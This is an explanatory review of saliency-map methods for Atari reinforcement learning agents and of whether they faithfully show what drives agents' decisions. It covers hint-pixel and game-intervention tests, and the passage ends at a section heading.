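# Whether saliency maps show the right or wrong reasons behind a reinforcement learning agent's decisions

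## What a saliency map measures and how it can be checked

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores how strongly each part of a machine-learning model's input influences its output. Researchers usually draw it as a colour overlay on an image. They developed saliency maps to explain image classifiers, and from the mid-2010s they also applied them to reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. They hope a map will show whether an agent does well for the right reasons, by using what matters in its task, or for the wrong ones, by using something that merely coincided with reward during training. A map can show this only if it is correct, which is surprisingly hard to establish.

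### An agent that acts from pixels

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives information about its current situation (the state), picks an action, arrives in a new state and collects a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Many agents also learn to estimate future reward. The state value $V(s)$ is the total reward expected from state $s$ onwards, and the action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives these as the standard definitions.

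Most experiments with saliency maps for agents use Atari 2600 games such as Pong, a table-tennis game for two paddles, and Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agents that Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* are typical. Each passes an 80 by 80 greyscale frame through four convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns, and then through a recurrent layer, which carries memory from one frame to the next. The network outputs one score per action and one number for the state value. A softmax function turns the action scores into probabilities. No part of the network is labelled "ball" or "paddle", so inspecting it doesn't directly show which of them the policy uses.

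The reward does not show whether an agent uses the right evidence either, because several features often carry the same information during training. *PerturBot* (2026) describes this problem in robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Such a policy succeeds on the kind of demonstrations it learned from whether it uses a shortcut or the real evidence. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes how an agent that can call tools may run an unnecessary search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training does not discourage this habit.

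Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used several learning algorithms to train agents on the Atari game Breakout. Agents trained with three of these, A2C, PPO and QR-DQN, reached similar final scores of about 400 points, but the QR-DQN agents had roughly 60% of their saliency on the bricks, against roughly 20% for the A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Altering a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of these agents.

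### The main families of maps

Saulières classifies 32 works on saliency for reinforcement learning, found in a literature search that stops at 2024. Of these, 15 use attention, 10 use perturbation and 7 use gradients. Saulières counts masking of whole objects as perturbation and gives relevance propagation no class of its own, but both differ enough from related methods to deserve separate treatment.

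A gradient map takes the derivative of an output with respect to each pixel, $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. It takes little compute and measures exactly how fast the output would change if pixel $i$ changed very slightly. But Greydanus and colleagues found the resulting pictures of Atari agents poor, and suggest this is because the small change that most raises an output need not look like anything that could happen on the screen. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, instead takes the gradient at a convolutional layer inside the network, uses it to weight that layer's feature maps, and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum as a coarser heatmap.

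Gradients can also be zero where there is a real effect. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradients can flow through. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon by changing a whole-number position index, so the naive gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere. This example concerns the console, not a learned agent, but a network that is locally flat at the current input poses the same problem.

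Perturbation saliency methods cover or blur part of the image, run the network again and record how much the output changes, without using derivatives. Choosing what to put in place of the missing part is difficult. A grey square, for example, removes information but also adds edges and a colour that the network may respond to.

Object masking applies the same idea to objects instead of patches. A program finds the objects in the frame by matching templates, paints over them one at a time in the background colour, and records the change in action value. In a Ms Pac-Man example that Saulières reproduces, the agent chose to move right. The map marked Ms Pac-Man and the pills along the path to the right, but not the icon for a remaining life. Such a map is much easier to read than one that marks scattered pixels, but it can only mark objects for which the researcher supplied a template.

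Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. At every layer it divides the score among the neurons under a conservation rule, so that the total stays the same:

$$\sum_i R_i^{\text{(input)}} = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{\text{(hidden)}} = f(x).$$

Beylier and colleagues chose it as their main method because it produces sharper maps than gradient methods and needs fewer passes through the network than perturbation. They also repeated their key results with gradient and perturbation methods.

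Finally, some saliency maps show attention weights, which the agent itself computes. A module inside the network gives each region of the image a weight, and later layers work with the weighted image. The researcher can display these weights without reconstructing anything afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is still a claim like any other, and that attention weights need the same tests as maps computed after training. For example, a later layer may make little use of a region that received a large weight.

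### The perturbation formula, step by step

The method of Greydanus and colleagues is the one later work on agents most often builds on or criticizes. It measures how much the policy would change if the current frame $I_t$ were blurred around a pixel position $(i,j)$.

First it makes a blurred copy of the whole frame, $A(I_t,\sigma_A)$, with a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma_A=3$ pixels. Then it builds a mask $M(i,j)$, a soft round spot with values between 0 and 1 that is strongest at $(i,j)$ and fades outwards with a variance of 25, which means a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The mask governs how the original and the blurred copy mix. With $A$ and $M$ as short forms for the blurred copy and the mask, the perturbed frame $\Phi$ is:

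$$\Phi = M\odot A+(1-M)\odot I_t.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The blurred copy dominates near the centre of the spot, and the frame stays as it was far from it. If the spot falls on the ball in Pong, the blur spreads out the ball's pixels and makes its position less certain.

The network then runs twice, once on the true sequence of frames $I_{1:t}$ and once on a sequence $I'_{1:t}$ in which only the latest frame has the blur. Let $\pi_u$ be the list of action scores before the softmax. The saliency of the position is half the squared change in that list:

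$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2 .$$

A separate map for the value estimate uses the same blur and puts the single number $V^\pi$ in place of the scores:

$$S_{V^\pi}(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\,\lVert V^\pi(I_{1:t})-V^\pi(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2 .$$

In the published pictures, the policy map is usually blue and the value map red. The two often highlight different parts of the frame, because an agent may use different information to choose its next move than to judge how the game is going. To save time, the researchers computed a score only at every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 positions on an 80 by 80 frame, and enlarged the result to full size.

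Blurring does not change a large area of uniform colour, so a policy that depended on the background colour would show no saliency there. The formula uses the raw scores because, as Greydanus and colleagues report, they gave sharper maps than the probabilities did. However, adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If blurring a region raised every action's score by 3, the map would show high saliency there even though the agent's behaviour stayed the same. SARFA, a later perturbation method, is designed to keep only the effect that is specific to the chosen action.

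### A toy Pong agent

Suppose a Pong agent has two actions, UP and DOWN. Let $e$ and $b$ be the heights of the enemy paddle and the ball above the agent's paddle. The agent scores UP as $2e+0.2b$ and DOWN as the negative of that. With $e=b=1$, UP scores 2.2 and DOWN scores −2.2, so the agent moves up.

Now erase the enemy paddle, and assume that the network then reads $e$ as 0. UP drops to 0.2 and DOWN rises to −0.2. Each score has moved by 2, and the saliency of the enemy paddle is

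$$\tfrac12\left(2^2+2^2\right)=4.$$

Put the enemy back and erase the ball. UP drops to 2 and DOWN rises to −2, so each score has moved by 0.2, and the saliency of the ball is

$$\tfrac12\left(0.2^2+0.2^2\right)=0.04.$$

The map correctly shows that the enemy paddle matters more than the ball, but it exaggerates the difference. The weights differ by a factor of 10 and the saliencies by a factor of 100, because the formula squares the change. On a normal colour scale, the ball would look as if it played no part. A gradient map of the UP score would give 2 and 0.2. Relevance propagation would give the same two values, which add up to the score of 2.2. A saliency of 4 also doesn't mean that the enemy paddle decided the action, because the agent still moves up when the paddle is erased. If the enemy paddle were at $e=0$, erasing it would change nothing and its saliency would be zero, even though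 the agent's rule would be the same.

A second agent scores UP as $0.2e+2b$. As long as the enemy paddle stays level with the ball, $e$ equals $b$ and the two agents produce identical scores in every frame, so no amount of reward data from such games could distinguish them. Their saliency maps can, because the second agent's map reverses the figures, with 0.04 for the enemy and 4 for the ball. This is the best argument for saliency maps, and it is sound in the toy example, but only because we can check the maps against the formulas.

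A saliency map can also fail in a simple toy example. Suppose an agent scores UP as the larger of $e$ (the enemy) and $b$ (the ball), and DOWN as the negative of that score. At $e=b=1$, erasing either one changes nothing, because the larger value is still 1. Both get a saliency of zero, even though the agent depends on nothing else. Heatmaps assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which is false here. Jacovi and Goldberg list this assumption but do not endorse it.

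### Faithfulness and plausibility

An agent acts for the right reasons when the features that drive its choices are the ones the task depends on, and for the wrong reasons when its choices are driven by a spurious cue, a feature that predicted reward in training but that the task doesn't depend on. In Pong, the task depends on the ball, and the enemy paddle is a good guide to where the ball is only while the enemy follows it.

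Whether a saliency map is accurate is a separate question from whether the agent's reasons are right. Jacovi and Goldberg, writing about language models, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what drives the model's output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. A faithful map of an agent that decides for the wrong reasons will look wrong, but an unfaithful map of the same agent may well look fine, for example by highlighting the ball in a game. An unfaithful but plausible map is dangerous because it leads people to stop investigating.

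Nobody can tell whether a saliency map is correct just by looking at it, because a highlight in a strange place could come from a strange agent or a bad method. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one, so people's judgements measure its plausibility. Checking whether an explanation improves its users' performance does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

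Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, which rest on differing assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions about faithfulness can change with the task and the model, and calls validation an open problem.

### What a known failure and a control agent add

Jacovi and Goldberg are right that there is generally no answer key for checking a saliency map, but an experimenter can sometimes create part of one by using a known failure, which is a flaw in the agent established without the map. The experimenter may have planted a cue and given the agent a strong incentive to use it, or the agent may reveal the flaw by failing in a telling way when the cue moves. The researcher then knows something about what the agent does use, rather than what it should use, and can check whether the map shows this.

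The tests in *PerturBot* show how behaviour alone can expose a shortcut. They come in pairs. A null edit alters the image without changing the correct action, and a causal edit changes the correct action by a known amount. For each kind of shortcut, $R$ measures how much the policy moves when it should stay put, and $S$ measures what fraction of the required change it makes when it should move. Both run from 0 to 1, and the combined score is

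$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}.$$

The score is 1 for a policy that responds fully to the evidence and ignores the cue, and 0 for a policy that makes none of the required change, however well it did in training. Because the score is computed without a saliency map, it could be used to check one.

However, testing a saliency map on a flawed agent alone is not enough. The map might highlight the planted cue because the agent relies on it, or because the method highlights bright things with sharp edges. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) found the latter in image classifiers that told cats from dogs. Some of the models were trained on photographs where a watermark gave away the animal, some on photographs where the watermark was uninformative, and some on photographs without watermarks. Five attribution methods, including gradient-based techniques and relevance propagation,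 highlighted the watermark on test images for all three groups. Whether a watermark was present explained over 45% of the variation in its relative importance, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. A test of only the models trained with the informative watermark would have made the methods look successful.

A saliency map can be checked against a control agent, which trains in the same way but without the flaw. If the map highlights the cue for the flawed agent but not for the control, the difference must come from something the agents learned. If it highlights the cue for both, it shows little more than that the cue is visible. Greydanus and colleagues made such a comparison by adding hints about the right action to Atari frames, and Maier and colleagues remark that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their saliency maps.

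A saliency map could faithfully highlight the cue even in a control model that takes no shortcut. Clark and colleagues explain that a good model may have to process an uninformative watermark in order to subtract it from the picture underneath. Their models that never saw a watermark in training cannot have learned to do this, yet the maps highlighted the watermark for those too. A useful test is therefore whether saliency on the cue differs greatly between the two agents, since requiring none in the control would be too strict.

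Planted flaws also tend to be easy to detect because they are strong and confined to a small patch of the image. A map that reveals one is evidence only that the method works for that kind of flaw in those agents. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question.

### Influence, object and purpose

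People often infer more from a saliency map than even a faithful map supports. They tend to conflate three claims: that a region influences the agent's output, that the agent uses the object in that region, and that it uses the object for a particular purpose. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) proposes a template for separating these claims. A researcher states which concept is salient, which representation the agent has supposedly learned from it, and which behaviour is supposed to result, so that each step can be shown to be wrong separately.

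The best Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the saliency lay almost entirely on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent exploits the deterministic game with a precise series of actions and has overfitted to this one opponent.

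The saliency maps measured influence, and blurring the ball in the current frame barely changed the action scores. Atrey and colleagues object even to this measure, because blurs and masks produce images that the game could never display, and the network's response to such images may mean very little.

A dark patch over the ball does not show that the agent plays without using the ball. The formula blurs only one frame, and this agent's memory still holds what earlier, unblurred frames showed of the ball. A map can also wrongly suggest that the agent uses the ball, because the blur spreads over several pixels and a bright patch could belong to either the ball or the paddle when they are close together. A better test is a game-state intervention, in which the experimenter moves the ball in the game and lets the game draw a normal image. If the action scores change with the ball's position,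 the agent uses the ball.

The conclusion that the agent memorised a series of actions concerns purpose and goes furthest beyond the data. It implies that the agent would do badly against an opponent that moves differently. This may well be true, but Greydanus and colleagues offer only the saliency video as evidence and did not test this by changing the opponent.

Beylier and colleagues accept that saliency alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature, so they recoloured the Breakout bricks after seeing where the saliency lay. The QR-DQN agents' performance collapsed, which is good evidence that the bricks' appearance influences what those agents do, but it does not show why. The agents might use the bricks to aim or to gauge how far the game has progressed, or the new colours might disrupt the filters that detect the ball.

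## Atari agents given hidden hints in the image

In one experiment, Greydanus and colleagues checked their saliency maps against a known answer by planting a cue in the game screen. They took a strong agent that had already learned the game, which they called the expert, and found its most probable action in each frame. They encoded that action as "hint pixels" at the top of the frame, with the pixel for the expert's choice switched on and the others off. In a game with four actions, the hint for the third would be 0, 0, 1, 0.

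The researchers trained two kinds of agent on the altered frames. The "overfit" agents saw true hints, and the control agents saw hint pixels with random values. Both learned by imitation, predicting the expert's choices rather than learning from reward. An overfit agent could do this from the hint alone, while a control agent had to use the ball, the paddle and other objects. They trained agents on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level on average.

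The researchers could not tell the overfit agents from the control agents by watching them play. This is unsurprising, because the hints stayed correct during play and an agent that copies a strong player will play much like one. But the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. The overfit agents' maps highlighted the hint pixels, sometimes together with the ball, while the control agents' maps highlighted objects in the game. Greydanus and colleagues take this as validation of their method, since it picked out a region they already knew to be important. In an earlier workshop version, they call the example "contrived" and describe validation as a secondary aim.

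### The student survey

Greydanus and colleagues also surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University to see whether people without expertise could use the maps. In a blog post, Greydanus (2017) describes them as engineering students with little or no experience of deep reinforcement learning. The students watched videos of one overfit agent and one control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each pair of videos, they answered multiple-choice questions, including one about which agent had the more robust strategy. The head counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

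| Videos | Overfit agent | Control agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without saliency maps | 48.4% (15) | 35.5% (11) | 16.1% (5) |
| With saliency maps | 25.8% (8) | 58.1% (18) | 16.1% (5) |

The blog post gives the number of students as 30, but these percentages only fit 31.

The students also answered a question about which piece of visual information each agent mainly used. For the overfit agent, 67.7% named the ball when they had no maps, and the same share named the hint pixels when they had maps. For the control agent, the share who named the ball fell from 41.9% without maps to 32.3% with them. Greydanus and colleagues think it fell because the maps showed the control agent following the ball, the paddle and the bricks at once. If so, the question suited the overfit agent better, since students had to name one main piece of information.

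Every student saw the plain videos first, so their second answers could reflect the maps, a second look at the same games, or both. No comparison group watched the plain videos twice. Students may also have guessed that researchers who add coloured highlights and repeat a question expect a different answer. The written comments suggest that the maps did matter, because students generally said they had switched to the control agent after seeing the other one attend to "the green dots". But because the order was fixed, we can't tell how much of the change came from the maps.

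The size of the effect is also uncertain. The control agent gained seven votes overall, but the percentages don't show how many students switched in each direction. If seven switched from the overfit agent to the control and nobody switched back, a sign test, which calculates how often fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, gives a probability of about 0.016. If ten switched to the control and three switched away, the probability is about 0.09. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the control agent. All 31 judged the same pair of agents in a single game.

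### How much the hint test establishes

The experiment has two strengths. The researchers knew where the useful information was before they drew any maps, and the control agents had hint pixels in the same place, so the mere presence of those pixels can't explain why the maps differed. Saliency maps did better here than with image classifiers, where several methods highlighted a planted watermark whether or not it was useful to the model.

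The experiment was also an easy test for saliency maps because the hint was small, stayed in the same place and always matched the expert's preferred action. Blurring the hint obscures the answer the agent is copying, so almost any method that measures how parts of the image influence the agent should highlight it. A naturally occurring spurious cue may indicate the right action only most of the time, may move around the screen, or may be an object that also has a proper role in the game, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong. An agent might rely on such a cue for some decisions and on the ball for others. The experiment doesn't show how weak that reliance could become before the map missed it.

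Training by imitation doesn't change how the saliency formula works, but it does affect how the agents came to rely on the hint. The hint contained what these agents were learning to predict, whereas an agent that learns from reward has to discover a cue by acting and seeing what earns reward. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how shortcuts arise in reinforcement learning or what they look like.

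Greydanus and colleagues report a clear difference and show example frames with boxes drawn around the hint pixels, but they give no detection rate. To estimate one, they would have needed several overfit and control agents per game, and observers who sorted the maps without knowing which agent each came from. Beylier and colleagues find this kind of evidence typical of the field, where researchers usually make maps for one trained agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

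The biggest gap is that the paper reports no test in which the researchers changed the hints to see whether the agents obeyed them. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, give a definition that shows what such a test would measure. They call a policy robust to a cue if

$$P(\pi(o)\mid do(\mathcal S=s,\mathcal T=t))=P(\pi(o)\mid do(\mathcal S=s,\mathcal T=t')).$$

Here $\pi(o)$ is the action the policy chooses for the image $o$, $s$ is everything in the game that matters for the correct action, and $t$ and $t'$ are two settings of the cue. *Do* means that the experimenter sets these values instead of waiting for them to occur. In the hint experiment, the experimenter would keep the ball, paddle and bricks where they are and switch the hint from "left" to "right". An agent that only copied the hint would then go right, while one that ignored it would act as before.

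Blurring the hint dims the bright pixel and makes it less distinct. This shows that the agent's action scores depend on the hint, but not that the agent would follow a false one. The difference matters most for the frames in which the overfit agents' maps highlighted both the hint and the ball. Perhaps those agents had partly learned to play Breakout and would have coped without the hints, or perhaps the ball had only a slight effect on their scores. Scrambling the hints and recording the agents' rewards would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. Greydanus (2017) released trained models for the overfit-agent results in *visualize atari*, the paper's code repository, so other researchers could have run this test.

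The overfit agents still very likely used the hints, because copying them was by far the easiest way to do well in training. But this is an inference from how the agents trained, and nobody confirmed it from their behaviour.

### Readings that the researchers did not test

The same paper also uses saliency maps to explain several agents trained without hidden hints. These explanations have weaker support.

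In Pong, the researchers first thought that their best agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed the ball at the top. They later concluded that the agent had instead overfitted to this one opponent, because the ball lacked saliency before the winning "kill shot". They argue that the agent has little need to watch the ball frame by frame, because the ball and the opponent move fully deterministically. After the shot, when neither paddle could change the outcome, the saliency was all on the ball.

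Another experiment in the paper makes it at least as plausible that the agent was relying on its memory of the ball. Greydanus and colleagues shrank the contents of the agent's memory by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. Memory seemed to matter most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call this result preliminary and note that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The same caution applies to the kill shot, which they did not test against a different opponent. Researchers later found that some other Pong agents follow the opponent's paddle, which is a different kind of dependence.

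The other three agents played worse than humans, and the researchers used saliency maps to investigate why. In Ms Pac-Man, where the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors but not the ghosts or Ms Pac-Man herself. Eating the dots changes how a corridor looks, so the researchers suggest that the agents used the corridors to work out where Ms Pac-Man was. The researchers then checked the rewards and found that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero rather than a penalty.

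This is the most useful of the untested readings, because the map led the researchers to a fact they could check. But the fact doesn't prove the explanation, because an agent that is caught still loses the dots it would otherwise have eaten, so it had some incentive to avoid ghosts. The paper doesn't report the obvious next experiment, which would have been to add a penalty for being caught, train new agents, and see whether they avoided ghosts and whether the ghosts became salient.

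In Frostbite, the player jumps between floating platforms. The saliency map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen, but the researchers say the agent should have attended to the platform it was about to land on. In Enduro, a racing game, the map highlighted the distant mountains and missed a nearby car. The researchers describe the goal and the mountains as distractions that keep the agents from playing well.

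However, both could be useful to a good player. The Frostbite agent has to reach the goal eventually, and the researchers suppose that the Enduro agent uses the mountains to navigate. A strong Enduro agent might produce the same bright patch on the mountains and differ only in how it handles other cars. The paper doesn't include such an agent for comparison or report a test with the mountains removed. The scores show that these agents play badly but don't identify the cause.

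The hint experiment does little to support these readings, because most of them depend on what the map doesn't highlight. The experiment showed that the map highlights a planted hint when an overfit agent has every reason to use it. To conclude that an agent ignores a ghost or a ball, we also need to know that the map would have highlighted the object if the agent had been using it. Blurring can miss an object that the agent remembers, and a ghost on the far side of the maze may rightly have no effect on the next move. Atrey and colleagues reviewed how researchers use saliency maps and found that the explanations based on them are often subjective and impossible to falsify. They recommend using the maps to explore what an agent might be doing, which suits the Ms Pac-Man case.

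### Later experiments with planted cues

A limited search that included work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that planted a cue in a game for an agent trained on reward and then checked whether a saliency map revealed it. The closest work is on agents that learn by imitation.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, printed a number for the player's previous action on frames from Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The previous action is a good clue to what an expert will do next, since the two tend to go together in recorded play. In Pong, agents that saw the number predicted the expert's actions better on new recordings than agents trained on ordinary frames, but they earned less reward when they played for themselves. The number now recorded the agent's own last action, so an agent that had learned to repeat it could get stuck repeating its mistakes.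 This design exposes the shortcut in the agent's behaviour, which the 2018 hints could not do because they stayed correct during play.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues used the same cue in 15 Atari games, with demonstrations from human players. They trained eight copies of each agent and tested each copy 100 times. The ordinary imitation agent scored lower with the cue than without it in every game, with losses ranging from about 1% in Freeway to 64% in Demon Attack and a median of about a quarter. It would be interesting to see whether saliency on the number varied in the same way. Lost score is only a rough measure of reliance on the cue, though, because an agent that always repeated its last action might do quite well in a game like Freeway, where the player crosses a road mostly by moving up.

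The attention maps that Banayeeanzade and colleagues publish come from a driving simulator. Their method trains the network so that activity in its last convolutional layer matches where human drivers looked. The resulting map highlights a cyclist, oncoming cars and the road ahead, while the ordinary agent's map is harder to interpret. But the map shows the same activity that training pushed towards human gaze, so it would look sensible even if the later layers made little use of those regions. Its appearance is therefore poor evidence that it shows the reasons behind the agent's decisions.

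In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran, Short and colleagues (2020) also trained agents with gaze data and inspected them with Greydanus and colleagues' saliency method. They report that gaze data partly reduced reliance on misleading cues, but they present this analysis separately from the saliency maps.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, added the previous action to the images of 27 Atari games. They compared ordinary imitation agents with agents trained while groups of similar-looking image features were randomly hidden, so that no single object was always available. In Enduro with the added hint, the agents trained with hidden features scored 522.8 on average, and the ordinary agents scored 241.4. The higher-scoring agents' attention maps covered approaching cars,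 while the ordinary agents' maps covered only a small area around their own car and the scoreboard.

This comparison makes it more plausible that good Enduro agents watch other cars. The 2018 reading of Enduro lacked a comparison of this kind. However, these maps also show only activity in the last convolutional layer, which may not affect the chosen action. Park and colleagues also don't say whether the ordinary agents' maps highlighted the planted number, so the experiment doesn't test whether such a map can reveal the cue.

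Park and colleagues' Pong experiment comes closer to a proper test, although its cue, the score display, was already in the game. They trained some imitation agents on normal frames and others on frames with the score covered. The agents trained with the score visible played badly whether or not it was shown, while those trained without it played well in both cases. They conclude that the first group had used the score to predict the expert's actions. They did not use a saliency map to reach this conclusion, so the two groups could be used to test one, with the first as a known failure and the second as a control.

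*Spurious Tool Use* is the nearest recent example for agents trained on reward, though its planted cues are text. The paper adds irrelevant phrases to the training questions of language models that can call tools. One phrase imitated a reference number from a web index, and another was an instruction for formatting the answer. Neither indicates whether the model needs a tool, so an agent that runs a search in response to one has learned a shortcut.

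## Claims about Breakout and Amidar tested by changing the game

Untested explanations like those of the Pong and Enduro agents were common. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited one of the main saliency methods for reinforcement learning agents, and found 11 that used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about how an agent behaves. All 46 described a highlighted region as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the claims had further experimental evidence, and none of the 30 based on gradient or attention maps did.

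Two of the three tested claims come from a 2019 paper by Annasamy and Sycara. Their maps suggested that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised positions in the maze, so they put an extra pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and kept to its usual path. Their Space Invaders agent tended to shoot from the far left. When they turned the triangular formation of ships upside down, it still shot from there but failed to clear them. The third claim, by Rupprecht and colleagues (2018), was that a Seaquest agent had not learned to bring its submarine up for air. When they let the agent play several games, it mostly died of suffocation.

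The survey's 46 claims are spread unevenly across 11 papers, with 17 coming from a 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues. Two of the 11 papers tested at least one of their claims. The survey also lists eight claims from Greydanus and colleagues, all without further evidence, because the experiment with hidden hints did not test them.

One claim that Atrey and colleagues consider unfalsifiable is that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. An experimenter could test part of this claim by putting divers and enemies in the same positions and counting how often the agent fires at each. If it fired at enemies far more often, that would be evidence against the claim.

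### Turning a claim into an experiment

Atrey and colleagues write their template for claims as a formula:

$$\{X\}\text{ is salient}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{the agent has learned }\{R\}\text{, resulting in }\{B\}.$$

Here $X$ is the concept, $R$ the representation and $B$ the behaviour over many frames. The Breakout example is the claim that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel through the wall, and as a result it moves the paddle to hit the ball towards that tunnel.

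The agent's weights stay fixed after training. Atrey and colleagues therefore reason that if it has learned $R$ from $X$, the saliency on $X$ should stay much the same when the experimenter changes the game but preserves $X$. They measure the saliency of an object as the average over a box around it, and they distinguish three kinds of change:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
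|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changes | same | same | adding noise that people can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | changes | changes | same | mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | changes | changes | changes | moving the player to a new position |

The term "fat-hand" comes from causal modelling and describes a clumsy intervention that changes more than the experimenter intended. Moving the player in a maze, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. Whether a change counts as fat-hand depends on the concept the researcher has in mind. Shifting the Breakout wall sideways keeps the tunnel intact but moves it from the right side.

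Ordinary saliency methods mostly produce distortions, because they alter the image after the game has drawn it. A game-state intervention changes the game before the image is drawn, for example by moving the ball, paddle or bricks, so the experimenter can describe the change in terms of objects instead of pixels.

Such interventions need a game that researchers can edit. Most work on Atari agents uses the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs the original games in an emulator and does not present their internal state in a meaningful form. *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduces rewritten versions of some of the games that let an experimenter stop play, export the state, alter it and resume. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders, which are not exact copies because the original source code is unavailable.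 The researchers compared 30 agents on each game, ten from each of three learning algorithms. Agents performed similarly on the original and rewritten versions of Breakout and Amidar.

An image the game draws normally can still be unlike anything the agent has seen. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with Amidar, a maze game in which the player earns points by covering each line segment of a grid for the first time while avoiding five enemies. They filled in one segment before the start, which put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but it earned about a tenth of its usual reward. They call such a state unreachable because no sequence of moves from the normal start leads to it. An agent's poor play in an altered game may therefore reflect general brittleness, and a saliency map of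 the altered screen may also be unrepresentative of normal play.

### Moving the Breakout tunnel

When a player clears a column of bricks in Breakout, the ball can pass through the gap and bounce around above the wall, quickly destroying many bricks. Researchers had suggested that agents learn to aim for such tunnels, and Greydanus and colleagues reported that their agent entered a "tunneling mode" in which the tunnel's location became salient. Atrey and colleagues found a similar bright patch on the tunnel in saliency maps of an agent they had trained with the A2C algorithm for 40 million steps.

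They then mirrored the wall, which moved the tunnel to the other side, but the saliency pattern did not move with it. Mirroring the ball and paddle as well, which kept everything in the same relative position, did not restore the pattern. They also slid the wall sideways by various distances. The saliency on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency still wasn't symmetric. They conclude that the saliency on the tunnel depended heavily on location and did not show a general ability to aim at tunnels.

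This part of the study gives example images but no measured effect sizes. A tunnel's saliency may vary a good deal from frame to frame even in normal play, and comparing the changes with that variation would have shown how unusual they were.

It is also unclear whether the result is evidence against the saliency method. Suppose the agent has learned to send the ball to the right side of the screen whatever the wall looks like. A faithful map may then highlight a tunnel on the right and ignore one on the left. The map would be correct even though the agent does not aim at tunnels, as had been claimed.

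Foley and colleagues had already found, without using saliency maps, that some Breakout agents do have such habits. They trained two agents with the PPO algorithm, one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. For every brick in the wall, they removed all the other bricks in its column, which left a tunnel that needed only one more hit. They ran 30 trials per brick, each with one life and up to four minutes of play, and recorded how long the agent took to remove that brick. The median ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick. Wherever the unfinished tunnel was, the agent with less training preferred to send the ball to the right, and the agent with more training preferred the centre column.

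The agent with more training scored an average of 777 out of a possible 864, and it also coped well when the experimenters launched the ball at unusual angles. So an agent can play Breakout very well and handle some unfamiliar situations without being able to aim at an arbitrary tunnel.

Atrey and colleagues examined saliency maps from other agents, so the habits of these agents can't settle what those maps meant. The one-brick test still needs to be run on the same agent that produced the maps. If the saliency of the tunnel were high in columns that the agent clears quickly and low in columns that it clears slowly, that would be evidence in favour of the map. The original claim about "tunneling mode" also concerned a different agent, which had recurrent memory. Atrey and colleagues tested agents without memory and say that their approach would not suit repeated interventions on agents with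 memory.

### Changing the displayed score in Amidar

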